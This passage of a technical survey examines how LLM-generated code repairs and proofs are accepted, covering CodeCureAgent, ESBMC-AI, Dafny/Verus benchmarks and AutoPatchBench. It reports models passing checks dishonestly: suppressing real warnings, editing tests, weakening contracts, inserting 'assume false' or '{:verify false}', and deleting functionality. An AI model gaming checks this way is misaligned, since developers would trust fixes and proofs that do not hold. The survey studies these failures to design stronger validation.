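Their own system, CodeCureAgent, uses those requirements as its acceptance test. A language-model agent first explores the project and decides whether the warning is real. A second agent then edits the code if the warning is real, or suppresses the warning with a `//NOSONAR` comment or a Java annotation if it isn't. An approver builds the project, checks that the warning is gone and no new ones have appeared, and runs the tests. If a check fails, the second agent gets the error and tries again. With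 the same model as the CORE rerun, CodeCureAgent produced plausible fixes for 968 of the 1,000 warnings.

In one case, the tests caught a change in behaviour that SonarQube could not have caught. SonarQube had flagged a program that unpacked archives without limiting their size, which left it open to a "zip bomb", a small file that expands enormously. The agent added limits on file size and compression ratio. The rescan eventually came back clean, but two tests failed because their archives exceeded the new ratio limit. The agent raised that limit and the tests passed. Without those two tests, the approver would have accepted a program that refused some archives it used to open.

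The tests do not always have such an effect. When Joos and colleagues removed them from the approver, it accepted only nine more bad fixes in 1,000. The fixes may rarely have broken anything, or the tests may rarely have exercised the changed code, and the experiment cannot distinguish between the two. CodeCureAgent can also edit a failing test if it decides that the test is wrong, so it could pass a test by changing the test instead of the fix. In the example Joos and colleagues give, the test was in fact wrong because it handled Windows line endings incorrectly.

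Suppressions are the weaker part of the system. A comment does not stop the project from building or change what its tests do, and it removes the warning by definition, so the approver has almost no chance of rejecting it. It passed 303 of the 304 suppressions. One of the authors inspected 291 of the 1,000 results, one for each SonarQube rule in the data:

| | Inspected | Wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Plausible code changes for real warnings | 178 | 8 (4%) |
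| Warnings the agent classed as false positives | 100 | 19 (19%) |

At least 18 of those 19 real warnings therefore ended with an approved suppression. Joos and colleagues regard such errors as missed repairs, since a suppression comment does not change the program's behaviour. That is fair for most of their data, where 88% of warnings concern code style and maintainability and only 1.2% are vulnerabilities. Suppressing a vulnerability warning is worse than a missed repair, because the next scan will not report the vulnerability either.

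CodeCureAgent's 4% cannot be compared with CORE's 55% to measure progress, because CORE's reviewers judged every candidate that passed one check, while the 4% covers only the first fix to pass three checks. CORE's reviewers also rejected unnecessary edits, not just harmful ones.

### Rescans in products

GitHub announced an automatic fixer for code-scanning alerts, now called Copilot Autofix, in November 2023, and GitHub's *Fixing security vulnerabilities with AI* (2024) explains how it works. According to Cao and colleagues, when GitHub evaluates the tool, it counts a suggestion as successful if the alert disappears, no new alert appears and the repository's tests still pass. They object that the tests exercise the program's functionality rather than the flaw, so this procedure does not establish that the vulnerability is gone.

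Copilot Autofix gives the user a single suggestion to review and leaves the decision to them. A newer, agentic version reruns CodeQL on its own fixes. GitHub cautions that this version uses the code-scanning query suite, so it cannot confirm fixes for alerts from custom queries or the extended security suite. In its documentation, Microsoft tells users to check that the suggestion resolves the alert and to test it before merging.

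*Multi-Agent End-to-End Vulnerability Management for Mitigating Recurring Vulnerabilities* (Zheng, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) describes MAVM, a research system that finds copies of known vulnerabilities in other projects. MAVM reruns its detector on each patch, then has a model review the patch instead of the user. This model, the validation agent, returns failed patches for another attempt. The detector looks for code that resembles known vulnerable code, so rewriting the code enough may silence it even if the vulnerability remains. That leaves most of the checking to the validation agent.

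### Deletions without a count

None of these studies reports how many of the accepted fixes were deletions. Cao and colleagues excluded deletions by design. Joos and colleagues did not count them separately among the eight wrong fixes, and CORE's reviewers recorded only whether they accepted a revision. Qi and colleagues found a rate of 90% among patches accepted by tests, but there is no comparable figure for language-model fixes accepted by a rescan.

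Larger studies tend not to measure lost functionality. Sajadi, Damevski and Chatterjee (2025) ran three analysers before and after language-model patches for more than 20,000 GitHub issues, but counted only new vulnerabilities. Llama 3.3 introduced 135, compared with 12 in the developers' own patches. A patch that only deleted a feature would get a perfect score on this measure. *SoK*, a survey of vulnerability repair by Hu, Li and colleagues (2025), defines a plausible patch as one validated "from a security perspective", which does not by itself require that the program still work. It also concludes that validation by static analysis misses many flaws because its rules are limited.

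The clearest example of a deletion comes from code generation, where a model writes new code instead of repairing old code. In *Rethinking the Evaluation of Secure Code Generation* (2025), a model wrote a program that passed every unit test but in three places let an attacker reach files outside the intended directory. The researchers then generated the program again with CodeGuard+, a technique meant to make such code safer. The new version had no vulnerabilities, but it contained only an import statement and a function declaration.

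## ESBMC-AI: language-model repairs accepted by a bounded model checker

A clean rescan shows only that the analyser no longer detects a problem. A bounded model checker should be harder to pass because it checks every execution up to its bound. In *A New Era in Software Security*, Tihanyi, Jain and colleagues (2023) used one to decide when a language model had repaired a C program. Their system, ESBMC-AI, pairs the language model with ESBMC, an open-source model checker for C and several other languages.

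### The acceptance rule

*Automated Repair of AI Code with Large Language Models and Formal Verification* (Charalambous, Manino and Cordeiro, 2024) gives the repair loop in pseudocode. ESBMC first checks the program. If it finds a memory-safety violation, ESBMC-AI puts the code and ESBMC's report into a prompt, and the language model returns new code for ESBMC to check. The loop ends when ESBMC finds no violation or the model runs out of attempts.

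No step in this loop compares the new program with the old one. ESBMC receives one program at a time, and each reply from the model replaces the previous code, so the original remains only in the messages to the model. The prompts include instructions to fix or repair the code, but none to keep the program's behaviour. To be accepted, a patch must compile and ESBMC must find no null-pointer dereference, out-of-bounds access, double free or memory leak in the result, but the program does not have to compute anything.

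Tihanyi, Charalambous and colleagues (2025), in a later version of *A New Era in Software Security*, give a small example in which ESBMC also checks for arithmetic overflow:

```
int x = 77;
int y = x*x*x;
int z = y*y;                  // too large for an int
unsigned int r = z / 1000;
```

The model's repair correctly gives `y` and `z` a wider integer type, so the multiplication produces the right value and ESBMC reports success. However, changing 77 to 7 or deleting the last two lines would also end the overflow, and the rule does not distinguish these changes from the correct repair.

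### The 2024 experiment

Charalambous and colleagues tested the approach on small neural networks written in plain C. They took 505 programs from the NeuroCodeBench benchmark and used a mutation tool to introduce small faults, such as replacing `<` with `<=`. They drew their samples from the resulting 81,129 programs.

The original benchmark also contained assertions about what the networks should output. One requires a network to restore a pattern of ones when up to three of its inputs have the wrong sign. Charalambous and colleagues removed these assertions because their dataset covered only memory safety. That was reasonable for a study of memory errors, but it left the verifier nothing to prove about the network's output. A network that always returned zeros could pass the memory-safety check, even though it would fail the assertion about the pattern of ones.

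Charalambous and colleagues tested GPT-3.5-Turbo, which is now several generations old, so its success rates are mainly of historical interest. They ran 144 prompt variants on 100 samples each, or 14,400 runs in all. The variants differed in their wording, in the role they gave the model, and in how much of ESBMC's report and of the code they included. Half contained as much of the code around the reported error as would fit in the model's limit of about 16,000 tokens, and the other half contained only the faulty line.

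When the model saw a window, it often left out large parts of it and returned only a few lines around the bug. The two settings gave very different results:

| Prompt type | Window: compiled | Window: verified | One line: compiled | One line: verified |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original ESBMC-AI prompt | 1.5% | 1.5% | 63.0% | 0% |
| Short, simple prompts | 1.25% | 1.25% | 16.9% | 4.25% |
| Role-playing prompts (range over six roles) | 0–2.2% | 0–2.2% | 31.8–61.4% | 5.5–10.5% |

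Very few window patches compiled, only 4% with each of the two best prompts. Every window patch that compiled also passed verification. One-line patches compiled far more often, but most of those that compiled failed verification or exceeded ESBMC's time limit.

Charalambous and colleagues call the window result "an interesting property" and do not explain it. They do not attribute it to deletion.

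### Deletion and its rivals

Deletion would explain the pattern quite well. The experiment put the model's reply back into the original program before compiling it. If a reply of a few lines replaced a window of several hundred, any code the model left out was lost. Most such programs would not compile, because the remaining code would refer to variables and functions that no longer existed. In the few that did compile, the faulty memory access might have been deleted along with the code around it, and by the subset argument ESBMC would then have had nothing to report. A one-line patch leaves the rest of the program in place, so it is less likely to remove the fault by accident.

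This reading faces a serious objection. The finding that the model omitted code is based on all the window replies, but only about 1% of them compiled. The replies that compiled may be the ones in which the model copied the whole window. If the model reproduced a long stretch of C without breaking it, it may also have managed to change `<=` back to `<`.

The window may also have helped the model produce genuine repairs. To correct an array index, the model needs the array's size, which is often declared on another line. A model given only the faulty line has to guess the size, and the resulting patch may compile and still be wrong. The limit of five minutes per program could also have affected the results, because ESBMC would have finished checking the window patches more often if they compiled mostly in smaller programs.

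The paper may also have reported the same window results twice. Charalambous and colleagues repeated the experiment without the punctuation that marks code blocks in a prompt. The one-line results changed, but the window results matched the first set in every column, to two decimal places. The model ran at a temperature of 1.0, at which its replies vary from run to run, so an exact match across all the prompt types would be very unlikely. The original results may still be correct, but the possible error is a reason not to rely on them heavily.

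The published data cannot settle the matter, but a little more data could. The reported rates imply that fewer than 100 window patches compiled, so someone could read them all. Even knowing how much of the original window each of these patches kept would help. If they kept nearly all of it, wholesale deletion could not explain why they passed.

Because the mutation tool introduced the faults, every sample also has an unmutated version that is a good reference for what the program should do. Running the patched and unmutated networks on the same inputs would reveal any patch that had changed the output, including a one-line patch that stopped a loop from running. Counting violations and timeouts separately for the one-line patches would show how many had left a memory error in place.

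### More attempts

The best single prompt in the first experiment, a one-line variant, produced verified patches for about 18% of the samples. Charalambous and colleagues then let the model retry after a failure, still showing it one line at a time, which raised the best result to about 25%. Most successes came on the first attempt, and going beyond three attempts helped little.

The ESBMC-AI experiment compared three ways of showing the model earlier attempts: the full history in order, the full history in reverse, or only the latest version of the code. The reverse order put the original code last, in the hope that this would stop the model from drifting too far from it. This was the closest the experiment came to protecting the program's behaviour, and it had the worst results. At a temperature of zero, where the ordinary history did best, the reverse history produced no verified patches.

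That comparison counted only verified patches, so it does not show whether the reverse history made the patches more faithful to the original. If some verified patches worked by deleting code, choosing the prompt and temperature that produced the most verified patches would favour settings that encouraged deletion. In one configuration, two prompts repaired the same samples with different patches. ESBMC accepted both sets, but its verdict does not show which patches, if any, preserved the network's output.

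### Human reviewers in the 2025 version

The later version of ESBMC-AI still ends its loop when ESBMC reports success. However, Tihanyi and colleagues say it is difficult to prove that a patch has not disrupted the original program, and they had at least three human experts check each patch. In an April 2025 talk, they listed equivalence checking (determining whether two programs behave alike) among the challenges for repair with language models.

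The talk gave results for GPT-4o on 1,337 short C programs in eight bug classes. The average program length in each class was between 70 and 85 lines. ESBMC verified 1,044 of the patched programs, or 78%. The rate ranged from 96% for accesses beyond the end of an array to 41% for accesses before its start.

The slides describe these results as human-validated, but the human checks have no visible effect on the figures. In six of the eight classes, the reported accuracy equals the share of patches that ESBMC verified, and in the other two it is within about one percentage point. Either the experts found almost nothing wrong with the verified patches, or the accuracy figures do not include their rejections. The first would be good evidence that the patches preserved behaviour, but the slides do not give the experts' decisions separately, so it is hard to tell which is true.

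The same results make it unlikely that most of GPT-4o's patches were large deletions. The average complexity of the code, a measure that rises with the number of branches, was higher after patching in all eight classes. For null-pointer errors it rose from 5.44 to 7.70. Adding a missing check creates a branch and so raises complexity, while removing a feature usually lowers it. A minority of the patches could still have been large deletions, since the average would not reveal them, and an early return behind a new condition would also raise the score.

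These programs were also short enough to give the model in full, so the omissions GPT-3.5-Turbo made when given only a window of code were less likely.

### The case for formal re-verification

In *ESBMC*, Dantas, Cordeiro and Junior (2026) survey the model checker's development and call formal re-verification a "substantially stronger guarantee" than passing a test suite. Cordeiro is ESBMC's lead developer, and they acknowledge this conflict of interest in the survey.

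The claim is right for the property that ESBMC checks, but a test suite can also check a program's output, which a memory-safety check ignores. One test that submitted a form would have exposed GenProg's patch for nullhttpd, whereas ESBMC's memory-safety check would accept a server that safely rejected every form. A repair loop that replaces its functional tests with a model checker therefore loses its check on output. Running both would avoid this.

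Dantas and colleagues acknowledge that a repair that passes the verifier is guaranteed to satisfy only the checked property, within the search bound, and may still get other intended behavior wrong. In the repair loop they describe, a repair is accepted once it passes ESBMC, with no step like the expert review in the 2025 paper.

The ESBMC project now presents ESBMC-AI as a platform for building repair methods, with an interface to external tools such as test suites, so a developer could add functional tests to the loop. According to the ESBMC documentation on GitHub, the basic repair method still passes ESBMC's output to a model with instructions to repair the code.

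### BMC-Agent's guards

BMC-Agent, the bug-finding system in which an agent tightened the precondition of `read_u32`, has a more demanding rule for accepting an agent's work. Cordeiro is one of its developers too. The rule applies to changes in a function's contract. An agent may want to add a clause to a precondition because the model checker has produced a counterexample that looks unrealistic. Sun and colleagues require such a clause to meet four conditions:

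- It is effective, meaning that it excludes the counterexample that prompted it.
- It is satisfiable, so the function can still start in at least one state.
- It is non-deleting, which means that any other counterexample it removes has already been classified as spurious.
- It is justified, because no known caller can reach the function in a state that violates the clause.

Similar conditions apply when the agent tightens the specification of what a called function returns. In that case, "justified" means that the function's actual code always meets the tighter specification.

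BMC-Agent does not enforce all four conditions, because checking the non-deleting condition would involve counterexamples that the model checker has never produced. A clause is effective by construction, and a solver can test whether it is satisfiable with the same `assert(0)` probe that detects vacuous passes. The solver check at the known call sites tests whether the clause is justified. Sun and colleagues prove that a justified clause cannot remove a counterexample that a known caller could trigger, so the unchecked condition matters less than it might seem, but the proof does not cover callers outside the code under analysis.

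These guards protect the specification, but BMC-Agent does not apply them to patches. When the system found defects in Linux drivers, Sun and colleagues wrote the 42 proposed fixes themselves, and the kernel's maintainers reviewed them and merged 14.

The same four conditions would still make sense for a repair tool. ESBMC-AI's rule contains only the equivalent of "effective", because it requires the reported violation to be gone. The equivalent of "justified" would be that the patch removes no behaviour on benign inputs. BMC-Agent can check its own version of "justified" because it examines the function's callers. A repair tool would have to compare the patch with the original program, which ESBMC-AI has at the start but overwrites with the model's first reply.

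## Dafny and Verus: proofs that pass because the claim was weakened

ESBMC-AI's model could rewrite a program but not the list of memory errors that ESBMC checked for. Dafny, a programming language with its own verifier, and Verus, a verifier for Rust, instead keep the claims in the same source file as the code. A model asked for a proof often returns the whole file, so it can change the claim instead of proving it.

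### Claims and hints in one file

In Dafny, `requires` introduces a precondition and `ensures` a postcondition. Inside the body, `invariant` introduces a condition that holds on every iteration of a loop, `assert` an intermediate fact, and `assume` an assumption. Verus has equivalents of all of these.

The method below should return the larger of two numbers, but its assignments are the wrong way round.

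```
method Max(x: int, y: int) returns (m: int)
  ensures m >= x && m >= y
  ensures m == x || m == y
{
  if x < y { m := x; } else { m := y; }
}
```

Dafny cannot prove the first postcondition, and swapping the assignments fixes the bug. Deleting the first `ensures` line also makes the method verify, because the smaller number is still one of the two inputs. So does adding `requires x == y`, because the method is correct when the numbers are equal. Putting `assume false;` at the top of the body makes the proof pass vacuously, and writing `method {:verify false} Max` turns off verification for the method. The last four edits are the Hoare-triple routes in Dafny's syntax, and the method still returns the smaller number after each of them.

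The `assert(0)` probe for vacuous passes, written `assert false` in Dafny, detects only `assume false` and `{:verify false}`. It does not detect the deleted postcondition or the narrowed precondition, because executions still reach the end of the method.

A model can edit loop invariants much more freely, because the verifier still has to prove the postcondition and a weaker invariant gives it fewer facts to use. Whether an `assert` is safe to edit depends on its purpose. In many Dafny programs it is a hint that helps the verifier find a proof, but in the C function `get` the assertion was the claim itself.

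### DafnyBench's acceptance rule

Loughridge, Sun and colleagues (2024), in *DafnyBench*, collected 782 verified Dafny programs, removed every `assert` and `invariant` from their bodies, and asked language models to put enough hints back for the programs to verify. An attempt succeeded if it met three conditions:

- Dafny verified the program.
- The model had kept all the `requires` and `ensures` clauses.
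- The model had not used `{:verify false}` or `assume false`.

Their binary search example shows why passing Dafny's verifier was not enough. Without loop invariants, Dafny reported that an array index might be out of range and that it could not prove a postcondition. Adding `assume false` as the first statement removed both errors, and Dafny reported "3 verified, 0 errors", the same message as for the genuine proof.

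None of the three conditions covers the executable code. The prompt prohibited changes to the given lines, but a model could change the program anyway and still meet all three.

### A changed starting value

Banerjee, Bouissou and Zetzsche (2026), in *DafnyPro*, give an example of such a change. The original loop moves elements no larger than `p` towards the front of the array `X`:

```
b := a+1;                  // the model changed this to b := a
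while b < n
{
  // when X[b] is no larger than p, swap it with X[a] and move a up by one
  b := b + 1;
}
```

The model proposed the invariant `a <= b <= n`. An invariant must hold before the first iteration, and this one fails if `a` equals `n`, because `b` then starts at `n+1`. The correct proof keeps the code unchanged and covers that case with two invariants, `0 <= a < b <= n+1` and `(b == n+1) ==> (a == n)`. The model instead changed the code to start `b` at `a` so that its invariant would hold.

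The edited loop examines `X[a]`, which the original skips. Suppose `X` is [1, 5], `p` is 3, `a` is 0 and `n` is 2. The original finishes with `a` at 0, while the edited version finishes with `a` at 1. The extra iteration would be harmless if earlier code had already ensured that `X[a]` was greater than `p`, but Dafny's result is the same whether or not it had.

### The diff-checker

DafnyPro, a system for generating Dafny proofs, rejects this edit before it runs the verifier. Its diff-checker uses Dafny's parser to find the annotations the model added, such as invariants and assertions, then strips them out and compares the rest with the original program. If the two differ, DafnyPro discards the attempt. The original includes the contract, so the check should also catch a deleted `ensures` line.

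The method depends on what the checker counts as an annotation. It must treat `assume false` as code or ban it separately. If it stripped `assume false` out with the hints, the remaining program would match the original and the comparison would miss it.

DafnyPro has two other components. A pruner deletes invariants that Dafny cannot prove and checks whether the postcondition follows from the others. This is safe because the postcondition stays in place. The system also gives the model eight general proof strategies written by an expert, such as reminding Dafny that a slice covering a whole array equals the array. Banerjee and colleagues report these gains in the share of programs verified:

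| Source of the gain | DafnyBench, Claude 3.5 Sonnet | DafnyBench, Claude 3.7 Sonnet | HumanEval, Claude 3.5 Sonnet | HumanEval, Claude 3.7 Sonnet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Repairs to the benchmark | 3.58% | 3.96% | – | – |
| Pruning | 3.19% | 3.06% | 12.26% | 5.66% |
| Proof strategies | 9.97% | 10.86% | 33.64% | 13.08% |

With all of them, both models, which are now several generations old, verified about 86% of DafnyBench.

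The first row shows the diff-checker's only measured contribution, which is unrelated to cheating. DafnyBench's script for removing hints had sometimes deleted only part of a multi-line invariant, leaving a program that did not compile. Banerjee and colleagues used their parser to repair all 70 such programs. They say that cheating inflated earlier results but don't estimate by how much, and they don't report how many edits the checker rejected. A checker that rejects false successes should lower a benchmark score, so a table of gains is poorly suited to showing its value.

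### How often models change the contract

*An Empirical Study of LLM-Generated Specifications for VeriFast* (Fan, Tran and colleagues, 2026) measured how often models make such changes when nothing prevents them. VeriFast is a deductive verifier for which C contracts and hints are written in special comments. The study gave Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-4o 303 C functions, each in three versions. One version described the intended behaviour in English, another had a formal contract, and the third had a fuller contract with details needed for the proof, such as which memory is allocated. The researchers compared all 2,727 outputs with the inputs by hand.

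The code kept its behaviour in 91% of the outputs. In 143 of the other 246, edits such as invented header files caused compiler errors. Another 102, about 4% of all outputs, had small changes in meaning, such as an added or deleted `if`.

The contracts changed more often when the model had to write them from a description:

| Input | Equivalent | Strengthened | Weakened | Other change | Functions verified |
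|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| English description | 649 | 103 | 114 | 43 | 24.6% |
| Formal contract | 859 | 25 | 2 | 23 | 29.5% |
| Fuller formal contract | 867 | 18 | 0 | 24 | 39.9% |

Models given a formal contract weakened it in only 2 of 1,818 outputs, while those given an English description wrote a contract weaker than the description in 114 of 909. Some of the 114 may be reasonable readings of ambiguous text, and the people classifying the contracts often disagreed. Even so, the main danger in this experiment was that models would write a weak new contract.

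Fan and colleagues count 92% of contracts as preserving behaviour, including the 5% that became stronger. A stronger postcondition guarantees more, but a stronger precondition, such as `requires x == y`, can make the proof easier. If some of that 5% had stronger preconditions, the 92% figure is too high.

VeriFast verified 855 of the outputs, or 31.4%. The behaviour figures include failed proofs, but a developer would normally see only the successful ones. At most 116 of the 855 verified outputs, or 14%, can have had a weakened contract, and the true number may be far lower. The models received no errors from VeriFast before answering. A repair loop that returns each error to the model gives it more reason to change the claim, much as Cao and colleagues' model silenced CodeQL only when it received the warnings.

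### Trusted functions in Verus

A proof can rely on an unproved assumption even when the contract is unchanged. In Verus, a programmer can mark a function `external_body`, and the verifier will then trust its contract without checking its body. Programmers need this for library code that Verus cannot analyse. But if they mark a lemma, a function that exists only to prove a fact, Verus treats that fact as an axiom.

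*Fewer Assumptions by Design* (Antoneac, Lucanu and Gavrilut, 2026) studies this in Rust implementations of a doubly linked list, where each node points to both its neighbours. The first proof, written by hand, used nine `assume` statements and three axioms. One axiom stated that deleting a node makes the list one element shorter, and another that the new list is the old one without that node. Anything Verus derives from these axioms is reliable only if the code really deletes the node, which is what a proof about deletion should establish.

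They then worked with Claude on a much fuller specification. The number of assumptions fell from 75 to 11, and Verus finally reported 45 functions verified with no errors. The 11 remaining assumptions all concerned the link between the chain of nodes in memory and the abstract sequence the list represents. The verifier's summary did not show that this link was unproved.

Antoneac and colleagues turned what they had learned into a "skill", a package of instructions and reference material that an agent loads before starting. The skill forbids weakening a specification to hide a bug, and instructs the agent to report the bug with a concrete counterexample. They ran it six times, on three implementations:

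| Implementation and model | Assumptions | Axioms | How precisely the contract fixes the order of nodes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Index, Codex 5.2 | 46 | 0 | Low |
| Index, Claude 4.8, asked for a full demonstration | 0 | 0 | Low |
| Index, Claude 4.8 | 0 | 0 | High |
| Index, Claude 4.6 | 18 | 1 | High |
| Standard library, Claude 4.6 | 0 | 8 | High |
| SlotMap, Claude 4.6 | 0 | 8 | High |

The last two runs trusted most or all of the functions that modify the list, yet they would rank among the best by number of `assume` statements. Antoneac and colleagues say that the standard-library proof cannot expose bugs in the implementation. The number of axioms can also mislead, because the fourth run's single axiom covered `link`, the function that builds the list by connecting neighbouring nodes.

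The second run has no assumptions or axioms, but its contract is weak. A contract with low order precision specifies which nodes are in the list and which are at the ends, but not the order of the others. An insertion that put a new node in the wrong place in the middle could still satisfy it. A tool can search for assumptions automatically, but someone has to read the contract to notice this weakness.

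Six runs on one data structure are not enough to establish a general rate, but they show that the strength of a contract and the completeness of its proof need to be checked separately.

### Locking the specification

*A Benchmark for Vericoding* (Bursuc, Ehrenborg and colleagues, 2025) prevents models from editing the contract by asking them only for the code and helper lemmas that fill marked gaps in each task file. "Vericoding" is the paper's name for generating code together with a proof that it meets a formal specification. The model returns one block of text for each gap, and a script inserts the blocks into the original file.

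The script also searches the blocks for ways to bypass the verifier, such as `assume(false)` in Verus or Lean's `sorry`, which stands in for a missing proof. If it finds one, the attempt fails, and the model receives the error and tries again. The list of forbidden patterns comes partly from cheating the researchers noticed during their experiments, so it may miss tricks that no model had yet tried.

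Bursuc and colleagues anticipated that a model might get around a locked specification by opening a comment in one gap and closing it in a later one, commenting out the specification in between. No model did this, but a script that checked only whether the original lines were still in the file would have missed it.

The lock does not help if a model wrote the specification and made it too weak. Many of the benchmark's tasks are automatic translations between Dafny, Verus and Lean, and a translator can make its output easier to verify by replacing a complicated postcondition with `ensures true`. Bursuc and colleagues therefore had a language model compare each translation with its source, and inspected samples by hand. AlphaVerus, an earlier system they describe, has the same risk. It repeatedly translates programs from Dafny to Verus using feedback from the verifier, which does not check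 the translation against the original Dafny contract.

They inspected five successful solutions for each language and data source to see what had passed their checks. Roughly 9% of the specifications were too weak and another 15% were poor translations, so in nearly a quarter of the sample a successful proof established something other than what the original problem intended. They found no cheating beyond what their checks had already caught. They don't blame the models for giving trivial solutions to weak specifications, which is fair, since those solutions met the specifications.

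### A frozen contract that permits deletion

Freezing protects less in program repair than in proof generation. DafnyPro can freeze the whole program because it only adds hints. A repair tool has to change the code, so it can freeze only the contract, and any change to the body that satisfies the contract will pass.

One of Fan and colleagues' examples shows how much room this leaves. The function `append_tail` adds a value to the end of a linked list, and has this contract:

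```
node append_tail(node head, int val)
//@ requires llist(head);
//@ ensures llist(result);
```

The predicate `llist` means that its argument is the head of an acyclic list, and it also gives the function permission to access the nodes. The real function creates a new node, walks to the end of the list and attaches the node there. Its proof takes 34 lines of annotations. If the whole body is replaced with `return head;`, the function never adds the new value, but it still satisfies the same contract because it receives an acyclic list and returns it unchanged.

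The contract rules out invalid memory accesses and cycles, as intended, but a patch that deletes functionality can still satisfy it unchanged. To prevent this, the postcondition would have to require that the result contain the old values in order, followed by the new one.

Freezing can also be too strict. Fan and colleagues object that it severely limits what models can verify, because some programs can't be verified without a stronger specification or a change to the code. One example is the helper `read_u32`, whose precondition had to require four readable bytes. A tool could freeze the contract by default and allow an edit only after a separate check, like the one BMC-Agent makes at a function's known callers.

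### Testing the specification

When a contract may be too weak, a tool can test the contract as well as the code. *VERINA* (Ye, Yan and colleagues, 2025) presents a benchmark of 189 Lean problems with tests for both specifications and programs. A specification should accept positive tests, which pair a valid input with its correct output, and reject negative tests, which have an invalid input or a wrong output.

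One of the problems is to remove the element at position `k` from an array, counting from zero. The precondition says that `k` is smaller than the array's length. The postcondition has three clauses: the result is one element shorter, the elements before `k` are unchanged, and those after `k` have moved one place to the left. With [1, 2, 3, 4, 5] and `k` = 2, the correct result is [1, 2, 4, 5]. The benchmark also supplies three wrong results:

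- [1, 2, 4] is too short.
- [2, 2, 4, 5] changes an element before the gap.
- [1, 2, 4, 4] has the wrong element after the gap.

Each wrong result breaks exactly one clause. If a model drops the clause about later elements, its specification accepts [1, 2, 4, 4] and fails the test. A postcondition of `True` accepts all three wrong results. Positive tests catch preconditions that are too narrow, such as `k = 0`, which rejects a valid input with `k = 2`.

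Ye and colleagues altered each positive test to make at least three negative ones, except where the output was only true or false. The median problem has 5 positive and 12 negative tests. OpenAI's o3, the best general-purpose model they tried, wrote correct code for 72.6% of the problems and sound and complete specifications for 52.3%. The model is no longer current, but the gap shows why a proof against a model-written specification needs a separate check. A specification can pass these tests and still accept a wrong output that none of them includes.

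MutDafny runs mutation checks on Dafny programs, which need no expected outputs. It makes a small change to verified code, leaves the contract alone and runs the verifier again. If the changed program still verifies, the contract may be too weak to rule out wrong behaviour. In the corrected `Max`, changing `<` to `>` makes the method return the smaller number, and Dafny rejects it under the full contract. After any of the four dishonest edits, Dafny accepts the method with either operator. The check catches the deleted postcondition and the narrowed precondition, which the `assert false` probe missed.

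For repair, the most useful mutation is deleting code. If a function still verifies without one of its statements or its whole body, a repair tool could submit that deletion as a patch. Running this check on `append_tail` before any repair would show that the function still verifies with the append operation deleted.

A mutation check can mislead whether the verifier accepts or rejects the changed code. Some changes do not alter behaviour, such as replacing `<` with `<=` in `Max`, which only affects the case where the two numbers are equal. The verifier rightly accepts these, and someone has to recognise them as harmless. If the code contains loops, the verifier may reject a change because it breaks an old invariant, even though the postcondition allows the new behaviour. A repair tool that can rewrite invariants could then find a proof that the mutation check did not.

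## AutoPatchBench: comparing patches with the developer's fix

A mutation check can expose a weak contract, but most C and C++ programs have no formal contract. For a vulnerability the developers have already fixed, their fixed program can serve instead as the reference for correct behavior. A generated patch that makes the program behave differently is probably wrong.

In April 2025, Meta released AutoPatchBench, a benchmark based on this idea, with 136 vulnerabilities from real C and C++ projects. They come from ARVO, a collection of more than 5,000 vulnerabilities that Google's OSS-Fuzz service found by fuzzing. For each vulnerability, ARVO supplies an input that triggers it, the developers' fix, and the means to build the program with and without the fix. Meta kept the cases with a reproducible crash, a usable stack trace (the list of function calls in progress at the crash), and a fixed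 program that survived more fuzzing. An easier subset, AutoPatchBench-Lite, has 113 cases whose cause lies within a single function.

### Build, fuzz, compare

A patch goes through three stages:

1. The patched program must compile, and the triggering input must no longer crash it.
2. A fuzzer runs on the patched program for ten minutes, using the same test driver that found the original crash, and must find no new one.
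3. A debugger script runs the patched program and the developers' version on inputs from fuzzing and compares their internal state.

A deletion can pass the first two stages, but the third can catch it if the missing code would have changed a variable that the script inspects.

The script first has to decide where to look, since the model and the developers may have edited different functions. It collects the call stacks that lead to each edited function and finds the lowest function they share. Suppose the developers fixed `read_length` and the model changed `copy_name`:

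```
main > parse_file > parse_entry > read_length     // developers' fix
main > parse_file > parse_entry > copy_name       // model's patch
```

The lowest shared function is `parse_entry`, and the script compares the arguments, local variables and return values of the two versions one level above it, in `parse_file`. If the model had put an early return at the top of `copy_name`, `parse_file` would receive an entry with no name, and the states would differ.

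To avoid counting harmless differences, the script runs each input three times and ignores any field whose value varies between runs. It also ignores every field with "build" or "time" in its name, because build identifiers differ between two versions of a program even when their behaviour is the same. This rule is rather broad, since it would also skip a `timeout` field that a patch had broken. If both versions time out, the script counts the behaviour as preserved. In some cases the triggering input never reached the code the developers had edited, so the script had no states to compare.

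The comparison can accept a bad patch or reject a correct one. If `copy_name` also printed the name, a patch that removed only the printing would leave the same values in `parse_file`, and the script would probably miss it. Shen, Li and colleagues (2026) object in *PatchBench* that two programs with the same behaviour can have different intermediate states. For example, a correct patch that gave the name a larger buffer might fail because the caller's record of the buffer size had changed.

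### From 60% to between 5% and 11%

Meta tried several models on the Lite set with a simple patch generator. The generator gives the model the stack trace and the source code of the functions in it, and asks the model to rewrite one of those functions. If the program does not build or still crashes, the model gets the error and tries again. The generator uses only the first stage, and Meta ran the other two after the generator finished.

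Each model produced a patch that passed the first stage in about 60% of cases, but one that passed all three stages in only 5–11%. Gemini 1.5 Pro fell from 69 cases (61.1%) to 6 (5.3%). The confidence intervals overlap, so these results cannot be used to rank the models.

Security experts then checked 44 of Llama 4 Maverick's patches that had survived the fuzzing:

| | Comparison accepted | Comparison rejected |
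|---|---|---|
| Experts judged correct | 5 | 0 |
| Experts judged wrong | 7 | 32 |

The comparison accepted all five correct patches, but five is too few to show that it rarely rejects a correct one. A method that wrongly rejected a quarter of correct patches would still accept five out of five about 24% of the time. The comparison also accepted 7 of the 39 wrong patches, so most of the patches it accepted were wrong. It was more useful as a filter, because it removed the other 32, which had passed ten minutes of fuzzing.

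The fall from 60% includes every kind of wrong patch, not just deletions. Some wrong patches add checks that other inputs can bypass, and others compute the wrong value. The fall also includes any correct patches that the comparison rejected. The generator's prompt contributed too, because it told the model to assume that the cause was in one of the functions on the stack trace. When the cause was elsewhere, the model could only treat the symptom. Gemini 1.5 Pro and Llama 4 Maverick are old models, and these rates do not describe current agents.

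### Cheating and retries

Meta saw patches that deleted code. It calls a patch "cheating" if it prevents the crash by changing or removing code without fixing the cause. Meta gives no count, but reports that the later stages caught most of these cheating patches.

Cheating was more frequent when the generator had the model retry within the same trajectory, meaning one continuous exchange. This is likely because the feedback includes crashes that remain but not features that have disappeared. Meta suggests allowing the model to answer "I cannot fix it", and accepts that this might lower the success rate.

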